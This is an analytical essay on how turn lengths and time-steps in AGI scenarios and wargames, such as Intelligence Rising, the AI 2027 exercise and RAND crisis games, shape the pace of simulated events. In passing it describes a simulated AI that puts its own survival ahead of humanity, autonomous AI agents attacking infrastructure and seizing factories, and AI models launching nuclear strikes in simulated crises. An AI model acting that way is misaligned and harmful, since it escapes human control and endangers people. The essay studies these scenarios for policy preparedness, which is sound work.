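# How scenario formats set the pace of events in AGI forecasts and wargames

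## What it means for a format to set the pace

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do every intellectual task about as well as a person, or better. People who expect AGI, or who want governments to be ready in case it arrives, write dated stories about the future, build numerical models, or run wargames in which players act as presidents or company heads and deal with the results of their decisions. All of these methods require deciding when events happen.

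Formats differ greatly in how much time passes between steps. In *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, each round of decisions covers two years. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), written for the American research institute RAND, describes a crisis exercise in which the second turn is set about a week after the first. *AI 2027* (2025), a written scenario by the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, covers the year 2027 in monthly chapters.

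Two years is about a hundred times as long as a week. Some of that difference arises because a crisis meeting and a decade of competition need intervals of different lengths, not because of disagreement about AI. Some intervals come from reasoning about how AI develops. Others may come from the length of a workshop, what makes a story readable, or an older game that the designers adapted.

*Game time* is the calendar time that passes in the imagined world, as opposed to the hours players spend at the table. A *turn* is one round of player decisions and represents a span of game time, which the rules may state or only imply. Written scenarios and computer models have no players, but they have a *time-step*, the interval at which they update the state of the world. Some sets of scenarios have no time-steps and instead describe the world in a *target year*, such as 2030. This also sets the pace,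 because every development they include has to happen by then.

These devices are not defects. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) requires game time to pass so that players face the consequences of their decisions. The designer chooses how much time passes, and turns can run from real time to cycles of months or years. Games about subjects other than AI also use long turns. The Atlantic Council's *Competitive Strategy Insights from Wargames* (2020) covers national-security games with two five-year turns, 2025 to 2030 and 2030 to 2035.

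### Preset pace, and a test for it

A format has a *preset pace* when its rules or parameters, rather than an argument made within it, determine how quickly events follow one another.

The format of a wargame does not have to set the pace of events. In 1905 Major General J. M. Grierson ran a five-month game of a war between Germany and France, with the detailed planning done in real time. The Admiralty had expected to ship the British Army across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, transports were so scarce that only 22 were running by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days. That figure followed from the number of ships rather than anyone's choice, so anyone who doubted it could recount the ships.

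Designers often choose a speed and tell everyone what it is. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes a tabletop version of *AI 2027* in which each half-hour round covers a few months and AI advances at the speed given in the written forecast. The players explore what might follow if that speed is right. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, builds its scenarios from yes-or-no questions, one of which is whether AI can make the whole process of AI research at least three times as fast. Speeds like these are set in advance, but because they are explicit, readers can see and dispute them.

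The speed a format sets is hardest to spot when it follows from a rule made for some other reason. In an early version of Intelligence Rising, each team could take two policy actions per turn. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, explain the limit as a way of making players' attention scarce, a sensible aim in a game about busy leaders. With two-year turns, however, the limit also means that a government gets on average one major policy a year. That is a substantive claim about how fast states act, and no player has to make or defend it.

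A rough test for telling these cases apart is whether the same events and arguments could run at half the speed, or at ten times the speed, without contradicting a stated premise. If they could, the format is setting the pace.

Grierson's crossing becomes impossible at ten times the speed, because the army would have to reach France in under four days, using ships that Britain did not have. Intelligence Rising tolerates much larger changes of pace. *AGI development role-playing game* describes a fan-made variant with five three-year rounds instead of the original's two-year rounds, and the players still bargain, announce their actions and receive new events from the game makers. Presumably the bargaining would work just as well with ten-week rounds. There is at least a soft limit on slowing the game down, because the designers of the original wanted the geopolitical situation to stay fairly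 familiar. That would be harder at half speed, when the game would cover twenty to twenty-eight years instead of the usual ten to fourteen. The designers therefore had a reason to avoid very long rounds, but not to choose two years in particular.

*AI 2027* gives a more mixed result. In its version of 2027, AI goes from mostly being able to do a research engineer's job to beating all humans at everything. The authors call this pace roughly their median guess and think progress could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. The year's events could therefore take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years, and a monthly chapter could stand for anywhere from six days to five months. The month is mostly a convenient unit for telling the story, but the speeds behind the chapters rest on separate calculations. Changing those speeds would break premises that the authors state, though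 they say they hold them loosely.

The test can show that an argument for a scenario's speed is missing, but not that the speed is wrong. A designer can pick two years for no good reason and happen to be right. Some limits on timing also go unstated because nobody bothers to write them down, such as the fixed dates of elections or the years it takes to build a chip factory. Speeding up a scenario tenfold may break one of these true but unstated premises, and the fair complaint is then that the scenario should have included it.

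The test also changes the speed of everything at once, so relative speeds stay the same. If each turn brings one step of AI progress and two government actions, relabelling the turn from two years to six months makes the world move four times as fast, but governments are no further behind AI than they were. The format also sets this ratio of government actions to AI progress, which is arguably more important than the overall speed for anyone asking whether states can keep up.

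### Two accounts of what drives change after AGI

Whether a given speed looks reasonable depends a good deal on what one thinks does the driving. There are two main accounts.

The first centres on an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves rapidly because AI is doing the AI research. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in the 1960s. Designing AI systems is intellectual work, so a system that does it well can help to build a better one, which then helps more. Many copies of the system can work day and night, and at first nothing needs to change outside the data centres of a few companies. The period between AI that can automate AI research and AI far beyond human ability is the *takeoff*, and believers in an explosion tend to expect it to last months or a few years. The outcome depends heavily on how much extra research labour can achieve when experiments still need scarce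 computing power and the easier ideas run out. Proponents accept that both constraints slow research, but they think the gains will outweigh them for long enough to carry AI well past human level.

The second account centres on *diffusion*, the spread of a technology through firms, governments and armed forces and the reorganisation this requires. An invention changes little until people use it, and using it well means redesigning jobs, retraining staff and settling who answers for mistakes. Factories took decades to get much out of electric motors because their owners first had to reorganise their buildings and work. On this view, a laboratory could have an extraordinarily capable system while most hospitals and ministries went on much as before, so the dates worth forecasting are dates of adoption. The main dispute is over how much of the delay AI itself can remove. Critics argue that a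 machine able to do a whole job requires less reorganisation than a motor did. Proponents reply that regulators, courts and purchasing offices will keep to their own timetables however capable the product is.

The accounts overlap more than their supporters sometimes suggest. Research could advance quickly inside a few companies while the economy changes slowly, and even in *AI 2027* the US Department of Defense is slow to integrate AI because of bureaucracy and procurement. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) treats defence as a matter of two rates, the pace of a country's own defence developments and the pace of science and technology available to its adversaries. Planners with long horizons have relied on these rates staying close, and the paper argues that AI will make them diverge. The accounts disagree about which rate governs the events that matter most.

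A format can favour one account of what sets the pace before the scenarios are written. The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 possible drivers of the future of AI and cut them to nine. It kept automated AI research but cut quick uptake, defined as more than a billion people using AI every week, as "downstream", reasoning that the number of users depends on what the systems can do and how developers compete. In the finished scenarios, *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, the fast worlds are those where automated research drives growth, and the gradual ones are those where progress levels off. A world with very fast research and very slow adoption has no category of its own, though it could still appear within one of the scenarios. The Centre published its reasoning, so the choice was deliberate, but someone who thinks adoption sets the pace would probably have sorted the drivers differently.

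### What the formats are for

The same pace of events can be fine in one product and misleading in another, because the products serve different purposes. AI-safety forecasters sometimes try to predict what will happen. Kokotajlo and colleagues write of *AI 2027*, "Our goal is predictive accuracy". National-security think tanks more often want to prepare officials and stress-test their assumptions. Rich Girven describes the aim of RAND's exercises as "not prediction but preparedness", and RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders and academics. Intelligence Rising is a training workshop, and CSER lists its first purpose as making radically transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible to policy teams and students.

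The work of government foresight units is closer to policy advice. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* came out of a full-day exercise that the Canadian think tank hosted with the government's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. Staff from Policy Horizons Canada, a federal foresight body, led two of the discussion groups. The Centre for Future Generations also writes for policymakers and calls its scenarios "not predictive". Economists mostly use growth models to estimate output over time, though a few also write scenarios. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point to Anton Korinek's 2023 work.

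Military gamers have long worried about mixing these jobs. The UK Ministry of Defence quotes Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College, who advised in 1966 that a game should aim mainly to give commanders either practice in making decisions or information for making them. The Ministry also warns that a single run can show that something is plausible but never that it is probable, and that a game that overstates or understates a factor's effect can teach false lessons.

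Intelligence Rising shows how the mix-up happens. Its designers made AI progress faster in the game than in their own median estimates. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give two reasons for this choice: they wanted players to come away thinking that progress might be faster than they had expected, and a shorter span kept world politics recognisable. These are good reasons for a teaching exercise, but they aren't evidence about AI. Yet Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) presented the project as six years of simulations that validate growing alarm about runaway competition. The article is more about racing than dates, but the designers chose the speed of those races for its effect on players.

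The game's sped-up progress turned out to be more accurate than the designers' own median estimates, "to our chagrin", as they put it, even though it was not meant as a forecast. That is a reason to take fast progress seriously, but it does not make the two-year turn a forecasting method, because the game offered no way to know in advance that its speed was the better guess.

A preset pace can also influence behaviour in exercises that involve no forecasting. In *Infinite Potential*, a companion report on a different RAND scenario, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found that players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had to act. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal processes. A designer who gives players less time may therefore get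 bolder advice without changing anything else about the crisis.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) offers a more direct comparison, with AI models playing the leaders in simulated nuclear crises. Nine games were open-ended, up to a maximum of 40 turns, and lasted 21.6 turns on average. Twelve had a deadline and lasted 11.1 turns on average. Some of that difference is mechanical, since a deadline cuts long games off. Outright victories were about equally common under both rules, but the deadline changed how the models played near the end. Half of the deadline games ran until the last turn or close to it, and in two of them a model that faced certain defeat launched a nuclear strike on the final turn. Twenty-one games with no human players are thin evidence about how a real cabinet would behave.

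## Turn length in games that play through the arrival of AGI

Players under a deadline know how many decisions they have left. Turn length affects players in a similar way throughout a game, because it determines how much can change before they can act again. This effect is especially strong in games that play through the arrival of AGI, because so much is supposed to change so quickly.

### What a turn stands for

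Military gamers often call a turn a move. *Wargaming Strategic Linkage* (Perla and Markowitz, 2009), a study by the research organisation CNA for the US Naval War College, explains that a move can represent any amount of time and that moves within one game can differ in length. In their view, players should be able to do roughly as much in a move as real commanders could do in the time it represents.

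Real decision-makers gather information, work out what it means, decide, act, and then look at the results before deciding again. The US Air Force colonel John Boyd called this the OODA loop, for observe, orient, decide and act. A natural starting point for designers is to make each turn as long as one loop takes the official the player represents. If turns are much shorter, players have to decide again before they could know how their last decision went. If turns are much longer, players miss decisions that their real counterparts would have made.

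People at different levels of command make decisions at very different speeds. Soldiers and pilots decide at the pace of a heartbeat, as Perla and Markowitz put it, while a president waits for information to pass up through a series of meetings and briefings. In their example, a game has three strategic decision cycles of thirty days each, and every day of fighting needs at least an hour of play, so ninety days of war take at least ninety hours. Adding staff doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse, because there are more people to coordinate. Perla and Markowitz see no technical fix as long as humans play at several levels of command.

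Designers have found partial solutions to this problem. In *Jutland*, a 1967 board game about the First World War at sea, players move fleets in steps of hours until the fleets meet, then fight the battle in steps of a few minutes. Perla and Markowitz call this telescoping time. Other games keep everyone on a common clock, which tends to leave some players idle while others are frantic. Designers can also work out some results beforehand. For a game about a humanitarian emergency, CNA prepared the likely consequences of several courses of action, so it could advance the clock by several months between moves with a believable account of what had happened.

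Game controllers can also jump ahead in time, and Perla and Markowitz tell a story in which this went badly. Major General Link of the US Air Force was playing in a large computer-driven war game. At the end of one day, his team told the controllers to keep bombing the enemy in certain places. When the players came back, the controllers had moved the game on by several weeks. The enemy had changed its line of advance on the capital Link's side was defending, but his aircraft had followed their last orders and spent the whole time bombing empty positions.

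The controllers' mistake was letting one side adapt while the other side's orders stayed fixed, not skipping several weeks. Every turn carries some of this risk, because players cannot revise their orders until the next one.

Choosing a turn length is harder in AGI games because events move at such different speeds. A company might train a new model in a few months, and AI systems doing AI research might produce important changes in weeks, while a legislature can easily spend a year on one law. A turn that suits the legislature is far too long for the company. If AI progress also speeds up during the game, a turn length that suited the company at the start will be too long by the end.

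### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising began as a free-form role-play in which players picked their own roles and a facilitator decided what happened. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes games of four to eight turns, each representing one or two years, so a game could cover four to sixteen years. The designers later settled on two-year turns, although the game had evidently worked with one-year turns.

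The structured version usually has four teams, two playing the US and Chinese governments and two playing technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. According to CSER, a game usually has four to twelve players and a session lasts about four hours, including the introduction and summing-up. Each turn, the teams negotiate and then commit to their two policy actions without knowing what the others have chosen. They also assign their AI researchers, whom the rules call talent, to projects. The facilitator then resolves everything at once and narrates the results. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a briefing for players, adds that at least one of the two actions must be public and that a round takes about half an hour.

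Technology advances along a fixed tree. In the version most groups have played, the tree has two branches, one for AI that handles language and models the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The top of its four levels contains what the designers call radically transformative AI, which can be either AGI, meaning a single system that pursues goals, or a broad collection of AI services. In the 2020 version, teams rolled one die for each unit of talent on a project, and a five or a six counted as a success, according to the players' briefing. If one success were enough, a team with three dice would advance about 70% of the time. Some advances bring extra talent, so better AI speeds up later research.

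On a plain reading, these rules also limit how fast a team can advance. Teams assign researchers once a turn and must finish one level before starting the next, so a team that begins at the bottom needs at least four turns, or eight years, to reach the top, however much talent it has. A facilitator could get around this by announcing an outside discovery. Relabeling each turn as six months would cut the minimum to two years, and whether progress takes eight years or two is a major disagreement in AI forecasting.

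Turn length also affects the victory conditions. A team can win by building transformative AI safely, or by holding a three-point lead over everyone else in military strength, influence, cyber power or money for a full turn, which is two years. Everyone loses if a score for global stability falls to zero or if someone builds transformative AI without adequate safety measures. Facilitators roll dice to decide whether the final system is safe and, every second turn, who wins a US election. They use their judgement for almost everything else, because players can propose any policy.

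Gruetzemacher and colleagues collected the impressions of three facilitators who ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. Companies nearly always raced each other when research was public. Governments mostly reacted to problems caused by the last generation of AI. Global stability typically fell from seven out of ten to two or three by the fourth turn. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked to stop the leader from finishing. More than one team often reached transformative AI on the final turn. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the winning team the option to delay deployment, but imminent safety concerns never led a team to do so.

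These are reflections by people who designed the game, ran it and wrote the paper, as they acknowledge. They had completed records for only 17 of the 43 games, and most of the players were already interested in AI. A bigger problem for the question of pace is that the length of the turn may partly explain some of the findings.

Slow government is the clearest example of a result that comes from the game's format. The designers intended companies to race ahead unless governments acted early. A US president gets two policy actions a turn, or four in a four-year term, while every turn can bring a new level of technology with its own products and problems. The facilitators noticed that American teams sometimes used their actions purely to win an election, especially in the turn before it. A team that uses both actions in that turn on the campaign has given up half of its policy actions for the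 term. Governments may really be this slow, but the game isn't good evidence of that, because its rules allow them so few actions.

It is less clear why players refused to delay. In a game with two-year turns, the obvious way to delay is to wait a turn, which gives rivals two more years of research, whereas a real company could wait six weeks. But a facilitator could improvise a shorter pause, and competition might have led players to refuse that too. It would still be interesting to offer the same choice in a game with monthly turns.

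Long turns also make it harder to respond to an attack. Teams commit to their actions without seeing what the others have chosen, so a company that learns during the facilitator's summary that a rival has stolen its research would normally have to wait to respond until the next turn, two years later in the game. In practice, facilitators are more flexible at the end of a game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe last-turn thefts that led straight to negotiations or further attacks, and others that drew no response.

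Avin and colleagues list their game's "sped-up timeline" as a limitation and say that they point it out in every debrief. But this warning is only about how soon transformative AI arrives. Players can rightly doubt the dates and still believe they have learned how far governments fall behind, even though that lag depends on the rules just as much as the dates do.

### The AI Futures Project exercise

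The exercise run by the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, covers a much shorter period and starts much later in the story. According to the project's *About Us* page, the exercise takes four hours to play and works for 8 to 14 people. The project has run it more than thirty times, and players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as congressional staff and journalists.

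Play begins in April 2027. An American company has just built a *superhuman coder*, an AI that does the coding in AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. China has stolen the system's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and can run its own version. Research is speeding up at the leading companies in both countries.

The game's designers start it in April 2027 because they regard that as the last point in their scenario that is anywhere close to a robust prediction. They think major government intervention is unlikely before someone has automated the work of a research engineer, and that no AI company is likely to have security good enough to keep China out in the near future. After April 2027, they expect major governments to consider extreme moves, so the future depends much more on people's decisions.

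This is a reasonable way to choose a starting point, and better than most games offer. It spends limited playing time on the period in which the authors think the players' decisions matter. But players skip the earlier years, so a player who thinks that governments would have stepped in sooner, or that better security would have prevented the theft, has to accept a world in which neither happened. Players also never test whether a superhuman coder would arrive on schedule.

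Adler, who played the AI, has described the exercise. About a dozen players sat round a table, in roles that included a US president, a chief of staff and one representative of the whole AI safety community. A dice roll determined the AI's values, which made it a system that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity. The players' choices shaped events, but the AI's abilities grew at the pace set by the forecast.

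Most runs end with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task. This is not very surprising, because the players start with the superhuman coder already built, and progress follows a forecast in which superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. Some runs end differently, which suggests that players can change the outcome, but thirty runs do not amount to thirty pieces of evidence for a fast takeoff. There is also some circularity, because *AI 2027* drew on more than a dozen earlier exercises. The runs are more informative about what varies between them. For example, cyberattacks always happen, while an invasion of Taiwan happens only sometimes and a full world war in only a few cases.

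Play starts about nine months before the end of 2027. If the "few months" that Adler gives for each half-hour round means three, the players get about three rounds between the superhuman coder and the forecast's date for superhuman AI. A four-hour session has room for at most eight rounds, and fewer if the facilitator explains the game at the start and leads a discussion at the end.

Published accounts of the exercise do not make clear whether each round covers less simulated time as AI speeds up. A commenter on *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, a call for a developer to build a version that millions of people could play, pointed out that the project has released little about the game's mechanics. If every round covers the same number of months, the AI changes more in each successive round, and players have the least control when the stakes are highest. Shortening the rounds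 lets players keep more control, but facilitators must then choose how quickly to shorten them based on how fast they think AI will accelerate.

An adaptation of the exercise shows how easily players can apply a game's pace to the real world. Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of animals and other sentient beings, ran it in Warsaw in September 2025 with 19 leaders of the animal movement. The scenario began in January 2029 and was played in four rounds over three hours. After the second round, the players learned that American companies had built AGI. One participant reported that the movement's normal strategies "didn't have time to play out", and concluded that the window in which to influence the future for animals was closing rapidly. That may be true, but public campaigns take years to work, and whether they had time in the game depended on when AGI arrived and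 how many months each round covered. The participant seems to have treated a lesson about what follows if AGI comes quickly partly as a reason to believe that it will come quickly.

Some designers do not seem to treat turn length as very important. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, has a game with five teams and an AI game master in which six rounds of about six months each cover mid-2026 to mid-2028. Six rounds of that length would last until mid-2029, and ending in mid-2028 would require four-month rounds. Players could easily finish the game without noticing the one-year discrepancy.

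Kwa (2026) used very short turns in a game for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Three METR researchers played themselves, with their real priorities, and imagined having AI that could complete half of the well-defined tasks that take a skilled person about 200 hours. Each turn represented half a working day and took 15 minutes. They got through four turns, or two days of game time, in two hours. The AI did not improve during the game, so the game can't show how capability grows, but it does show what half-day turns can reveal.

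The players mostly noticed how much they had to wait. The AI could carry out an idea almost as soon as someone had it, so people spent their time reading results and checking work, while slow experiments and waits for colleagues' feedback held up projects. Kwa sketched a future project that would last about 42 days, with the AI agents working for only about eight hours of that time. Seventeen such projects would fit end to end into one turn of Intelligence Rising, and players would see none of the delays. Short turns can therefore expose the bottlenecks that slow AI progress, so they do not always make it look faster.

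### What turn length does to the arithmetic

Three simple calculations illustrate how much difference turn length can make. They use convenient numbers, not estimates of how fast AI is improving.

Suppose that some measure of AI capability doubles every four months whatever the players do. Between one decision and the next, it rises to 64 times its earlier level in a game with two-year turns, about 2.8 times with six-month turns, and about 1.2 times with monthly turns. A government that can act four times per doubling with monthly turns acts only once every six doublings with two-year turns, so the systems it makes rules for may be obsolete long before it can change those rules.

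If the rules allow one technological advance per turn, a game covering ten years will contain five advances with two-year turns and 120 with monthly turns. Technology advances 24 times as fast in the monthly version, even though nobody has claimed that AI progress would be faster.

| Turn length | Doublings between decisions | Growth between decisions | Turns per doubling | Advances in ten years, at one a turn |
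|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 6 | 64-fold | One-sixth | 5 |
| Six months | 1.5 | 2.8-fold | Two-thirds | 20 |
| One month | 0.25 | 1.2-fold | 4 | 120 |

These two calculations describe different faults, and fixing one can cause the other. If AI improves at a realistic speed per calendar year, long turns leave players with very few decisions while it happens. A designer can protect those decisions by allowing only one modest advance per turn, but then long turns make AI progress slow. Only short turns allow both fast progress and plenty of decisions.

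The remaining calculation concerns growth that speeds itself up, as in an intelligence explosion. Let *A* be the level of AI capability, starting at 1, and suppose that its rate of growth is the square of its current level:

dA/dt = A²

When capability doubles, it grows four times as fast. The exact solution is A = 1/(1 − t), so capability reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99, and becomes infinite at t = 1.

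A game cannot follow a curve like this continuously. The simplest rule is to calculate the growth rate from the level at the start of each turn and apply it for the whole turn. With turns of length 0.5, the first turn takes capability from 1 to 1 + 0.5 × 1² = 1.5, and the second takes it to 1.5 + 0.5 × 1.5², or about 2.6. At t = 1, when the true curve has gone to infinity, the game's capability level is still only about 2.6. It reaches about 3.7 with turns of 0.25 and about 6.1 with turns of 0.1.

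The rule always underestimates capability. Growth during a turn should immediately speed up further growth, but the rule delays this effect until the next turn. With turns of 0.5, capability does not pass 10 until the turn that ends at t = 2, more than twice as late as it should. Someone watching that game would see quick but manageable progress and might conclude that an explosion is unlikely, even though the equation behind the game produces one.

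Nothing real becomes infinite, and the equation is an extreme version of the argument for an explosion, so a slower curve might well be closer to the truth. But the game would then be right by accident, because its designer never considered what might slow AI down, such as a shortage of computing power.

Intelligence Rising has a mild form of this problem. When a team gains talent from a new language model, the extra researchers can't help until the next assignment, up to two years later. In a game of five to seven turns, AI that speeds up AI research has very few chances to build on its own gains. The designers made progress on the tree faster than they actually expected, which counteracts this to some degree, though they give other reasons for doing so. The AI Futures Project exercise avoids the problem because its AI follows a forecast instead of being recalculated every round.

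Long turns can slow down modelled progress, but designers who notice this can correct for it. It is much harder to make up for the chances to make decisions that players lose. Even if a facilitator calculates two years of AI progress accurately, the players cannot respond until those two years have passed. RAND's crisis exercises avoid this problem by holding AI capability fixed while the players talk, but that would not work in a game about capability growing.

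### Fitting the game into an afternoon

The designers can fairly reply to much of this that people have to be able to finish the game. At half an hour a round, ten years of monthly turns would take sixty hours, and fourteen years would take eighty-four. Few government ministers or company executives will give a role-play that much time. Full-scale wargames can run for several days or more than a week, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that they take from months to over a year to plan and need many more staff.

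Existing sessions also have little time to spare. Axios reported that a game of Intelligence Rising usually takes four to five hours, and a cut-down version about three. Gruetzemacher told the outlet that the team had spent a lot of time trying to shorten it further and that "it just doesn't work". More detail can also overwhelm players. Avin and colleagues found that as the number of possible research projects grew, players often picked one at random or settled quickly for something good enough. If each turn covered less time, players would have to make these choices more often.

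All this is a strong argument for having few turns, but it doesn't show how long each should be. An afternoon has room for perhaps six rounds of decisions, so a game that covers twelve years will have two-year turns, and one that covers eighteen months will have three-month turns. Intelligence Rising may have two-year turns simply because its designers divided the period they had chosen by the number of rounds people would sit through. The AI Futures Project can use shorter turns mainly because it skips everything before April 2027.

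Telescoping time would avoid some of these problems. Four two-year turns followed by four three-month turns would cover nine years in the same four hours as eight equal turns. Governments could prepare in the early years, and everyone could make more decisions near the end. Perla and Markowitz warn that changes of clock speed can confuse inexperienced players, so the facilitator would have to explain them clearly.

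Deciding when to change the turn length is difficult. If the designer fixes the date beforehand, the pace is still preset, because the date amounts to a prediction of when takeoff begins. *Jutland* handles this better because players switch to the detailed steps when their fleets meet. An AGI game could likewise switch to shorter turns when a team first builds a superhuman coder. The timing would then depend partly on what the players had done, including whether they had tried to stop anyone from building one.

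## Crisis exercises that hold AI capability still

A designer can also leave AI progress out of the game. In RAND's "Day After" exercises, players spend two hours advising on one crisis, and the script determines what AI can do. Nobody has to work out how much AI should improve in each round, because any improvement is already in the script.

### A format built for nuclear crises

RAND developed the format for the US Air Force in the early 1990s, when the Soviet Union had just broken up and more countries seemed likely to build nuclear weapons. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes four series of exercises with 239 participants from government departments, Congress, research institutes and the press. Teams of six to twelve acted as advisers to the president. On "the day of", something upset the nuclear status quo, and by "the day after", someone had used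 a nuclear weapon. The teams then went back to "the day before", months or years earlier, and considered what the government could do to make such a crisis less likely or less damaging. At each step they wrote the president a memo.

RAND wanted to survey opinion in Washington. It considered a conventional game, with one team playing the United States and another playing a new nuclear power, but rejected it partly because each game might unfold differently, making the teams' answers hard to compare. With a fixed script, every team faces the same crisis, so differences between their answers come from the teams themselves. Most AGI games have a weaker reason than this for the length of their turns.

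Nuclear crisis exercises also lost very little realism by holding technology still, because bombs do not become more powerful in the week after someone uses one, and no country can build a new arsenal in that time.

The assumption was harder to justify when RAND turned to attacks on computer networks. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes an exercise that RAND ran six times between January and June 1995. In its scenario, set around 2000, Iran threatens Saudi Arabia and cyberattacks reach the United States. Networks were changing quickly, and participants disagreed about whether constant attacks would lead networks to develop good defences on their own. A single crisis at one level of technology could not settle that. The designers also admitted that they had deliberately put the most serious threats they knew of into one short period, which is a good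 way to start a discussion but does not show how often such attacks would happen.

In the AGI version, ten to sixteen people with no preparation simulate a meeting of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, where the heads of the main security departments agree on advice for the president. Smith and colleagues explain that an expert briefs the players on the crisis, and a facilitator playing the National Security Advisor leads them through their aims and options. The second turn brings new information, usually bad. RAND writes both turns beforehand, so the players' advice in the first doesn't affect the second. The return to "the day before" is now optional.

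Around the time RAND published its first results in October 2025, Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time.

### What changes between the turns

The table covers three of RAND's American scenarios and a set of exercises for European officials. Girven also mentions a scenario called Cyber Surprise.

| Exercise | Runs | Players | Crisis | What changes about AI |
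|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | 10–16 a run | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months | A US company says it has reached AGI |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 50 in total | A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles | The attackers turn out to be AI agents, which are spreading |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | 119 in total | An AI-generated virus escapes and causes a pandemic | States and other groups race to get similar weapons |
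| Germany, the Netherlands and France | 3 | 15–20 a run | Criminals use a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks | A rival model with equivalent abilities appears, with few safeguards |

RAND's summaries of Two Moonshots and Viral Uplift do not give the interval between turns. In Robot Insurgency, the interval is about a week. During that week, investigators discover that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack, and the agents spread through computer systems worldwide and start taking over factories. The players then know more and face agents in more places, but those agents need not have become more capable.

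The 50 players were 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Their advice depended mostly on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves around Taiwan. If an AI was acting alone, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They did not think the United States could do both, so in the first turn they also looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that the attack might have compromised. In the second turn they wanted to fight back but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area.

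Two Moonshots is the clearest exception to the rule that AI capability stays fixed, because the American company crosses a performance threshold between turns. But the company's claim might be wrong, and Predd and colleagues found that players spent much of their effort judging whether to believe such claims. The announcement also comes at the same point in every run, whatever the players recommend. Many wanted to speed up American companies with more capital, looser energy rules and access to sensitive government data. Others worried more about safety and would have given up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

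In Viral Uplift and the European exercises, access to AI-enabled weapons or tools spreads, but the script does not require AI itself to improve. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that players argued about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. The European version makes that choice harder. In its second turn, according to *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), the rival model is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it. The government loses the influence it had with the first model, when it could put some pressure on the developer.

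A script like this assumes a speed even though AI gets no better, because it sets how long a government has between the misuse of a leading model and the arrival of a free equivalent. Rules for the first developer are hardly worth writing if that gap is a few weeks, but if it is two years, they could give the government time to protect hospitals and power stations. Players can discuss what they would do in either case, but they can't learn from the exercise which is more likely.

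### A year ahead, with today's defences

Holding AI capability fixed for a week is reasonable even if AI is improving very quickly. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. In early 2026, Kwa estimated that the best models had a time horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, and expected it to reach about 200 hours in 12 to 18 months. That 17-fold increase is a doubling every three to four and a half months, or growth of only 4% to 6% in a week, which players would not notice.

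RAND makes a bigger assumption before play starts. It sets its crises 12 to 18 months in the future but tells players that technology and world politics have not changed much, except where the scenario specifies otherwise. Smith and colleagues chose such a near date because AI was improving fast enough to make an early crisis worth exploring. But Kwa later expected time horizons to grow 17-fold in 12 to 18 months. RAND began running Robot Insurgency in spring 2025, so progress over its window may not match Kwa's rate exactly, but AI can clearly change a lot in that time.

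Under this assumption, the script gives the attackers whatever new abilities the story needs, while the defenders have roughly today's networks, weaknesses and tools. Many players concluded that current capabilities would not be enough against such an attack. They may well be right, but defenders in a real crisis would also have had another year of AI progress. In every run, at least some players wanted to develop AI for cyberdefence and asked for a plan to keep that research going during an attack. The exercise ended before they could see whether it would work.

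METR's game had the opposite imbalance. The three researchers had AI from the future, while the rest of the world, including the companies whose models they study, stayed in February 2026. At an 80% success rate, their AI's time horizon was 40 hours rather than 200, and it ran twice as fast as the quickest version of Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model of the time. Kwa, who ran the game, decided how well the AI did on tasks where success was hard to check.

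Most participants thought they had worked three to five times as fast as they could with the AI of February 2026, so that two days in the game produced one or two weeks of normal work. This is *labour uplift*, a measure of how much more productive AI makes the people using it, and it is not the same as how much faster AI itself progresses. Kwa used the lower figure to estimate how speed depends on the time horizon:

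speed-up ∝ (time horizon)^0.39

The exponent follows from the two numbers, since 17^0.39 is about 3. With that exponent, each doubling of the time horizon makes the team about 31% faster. If the true speed-up was fivefold, the exponent would be about 0.57 and each doubling would make the team about 48% faster. Either way, the team speeds up much less than the time horizon grows.

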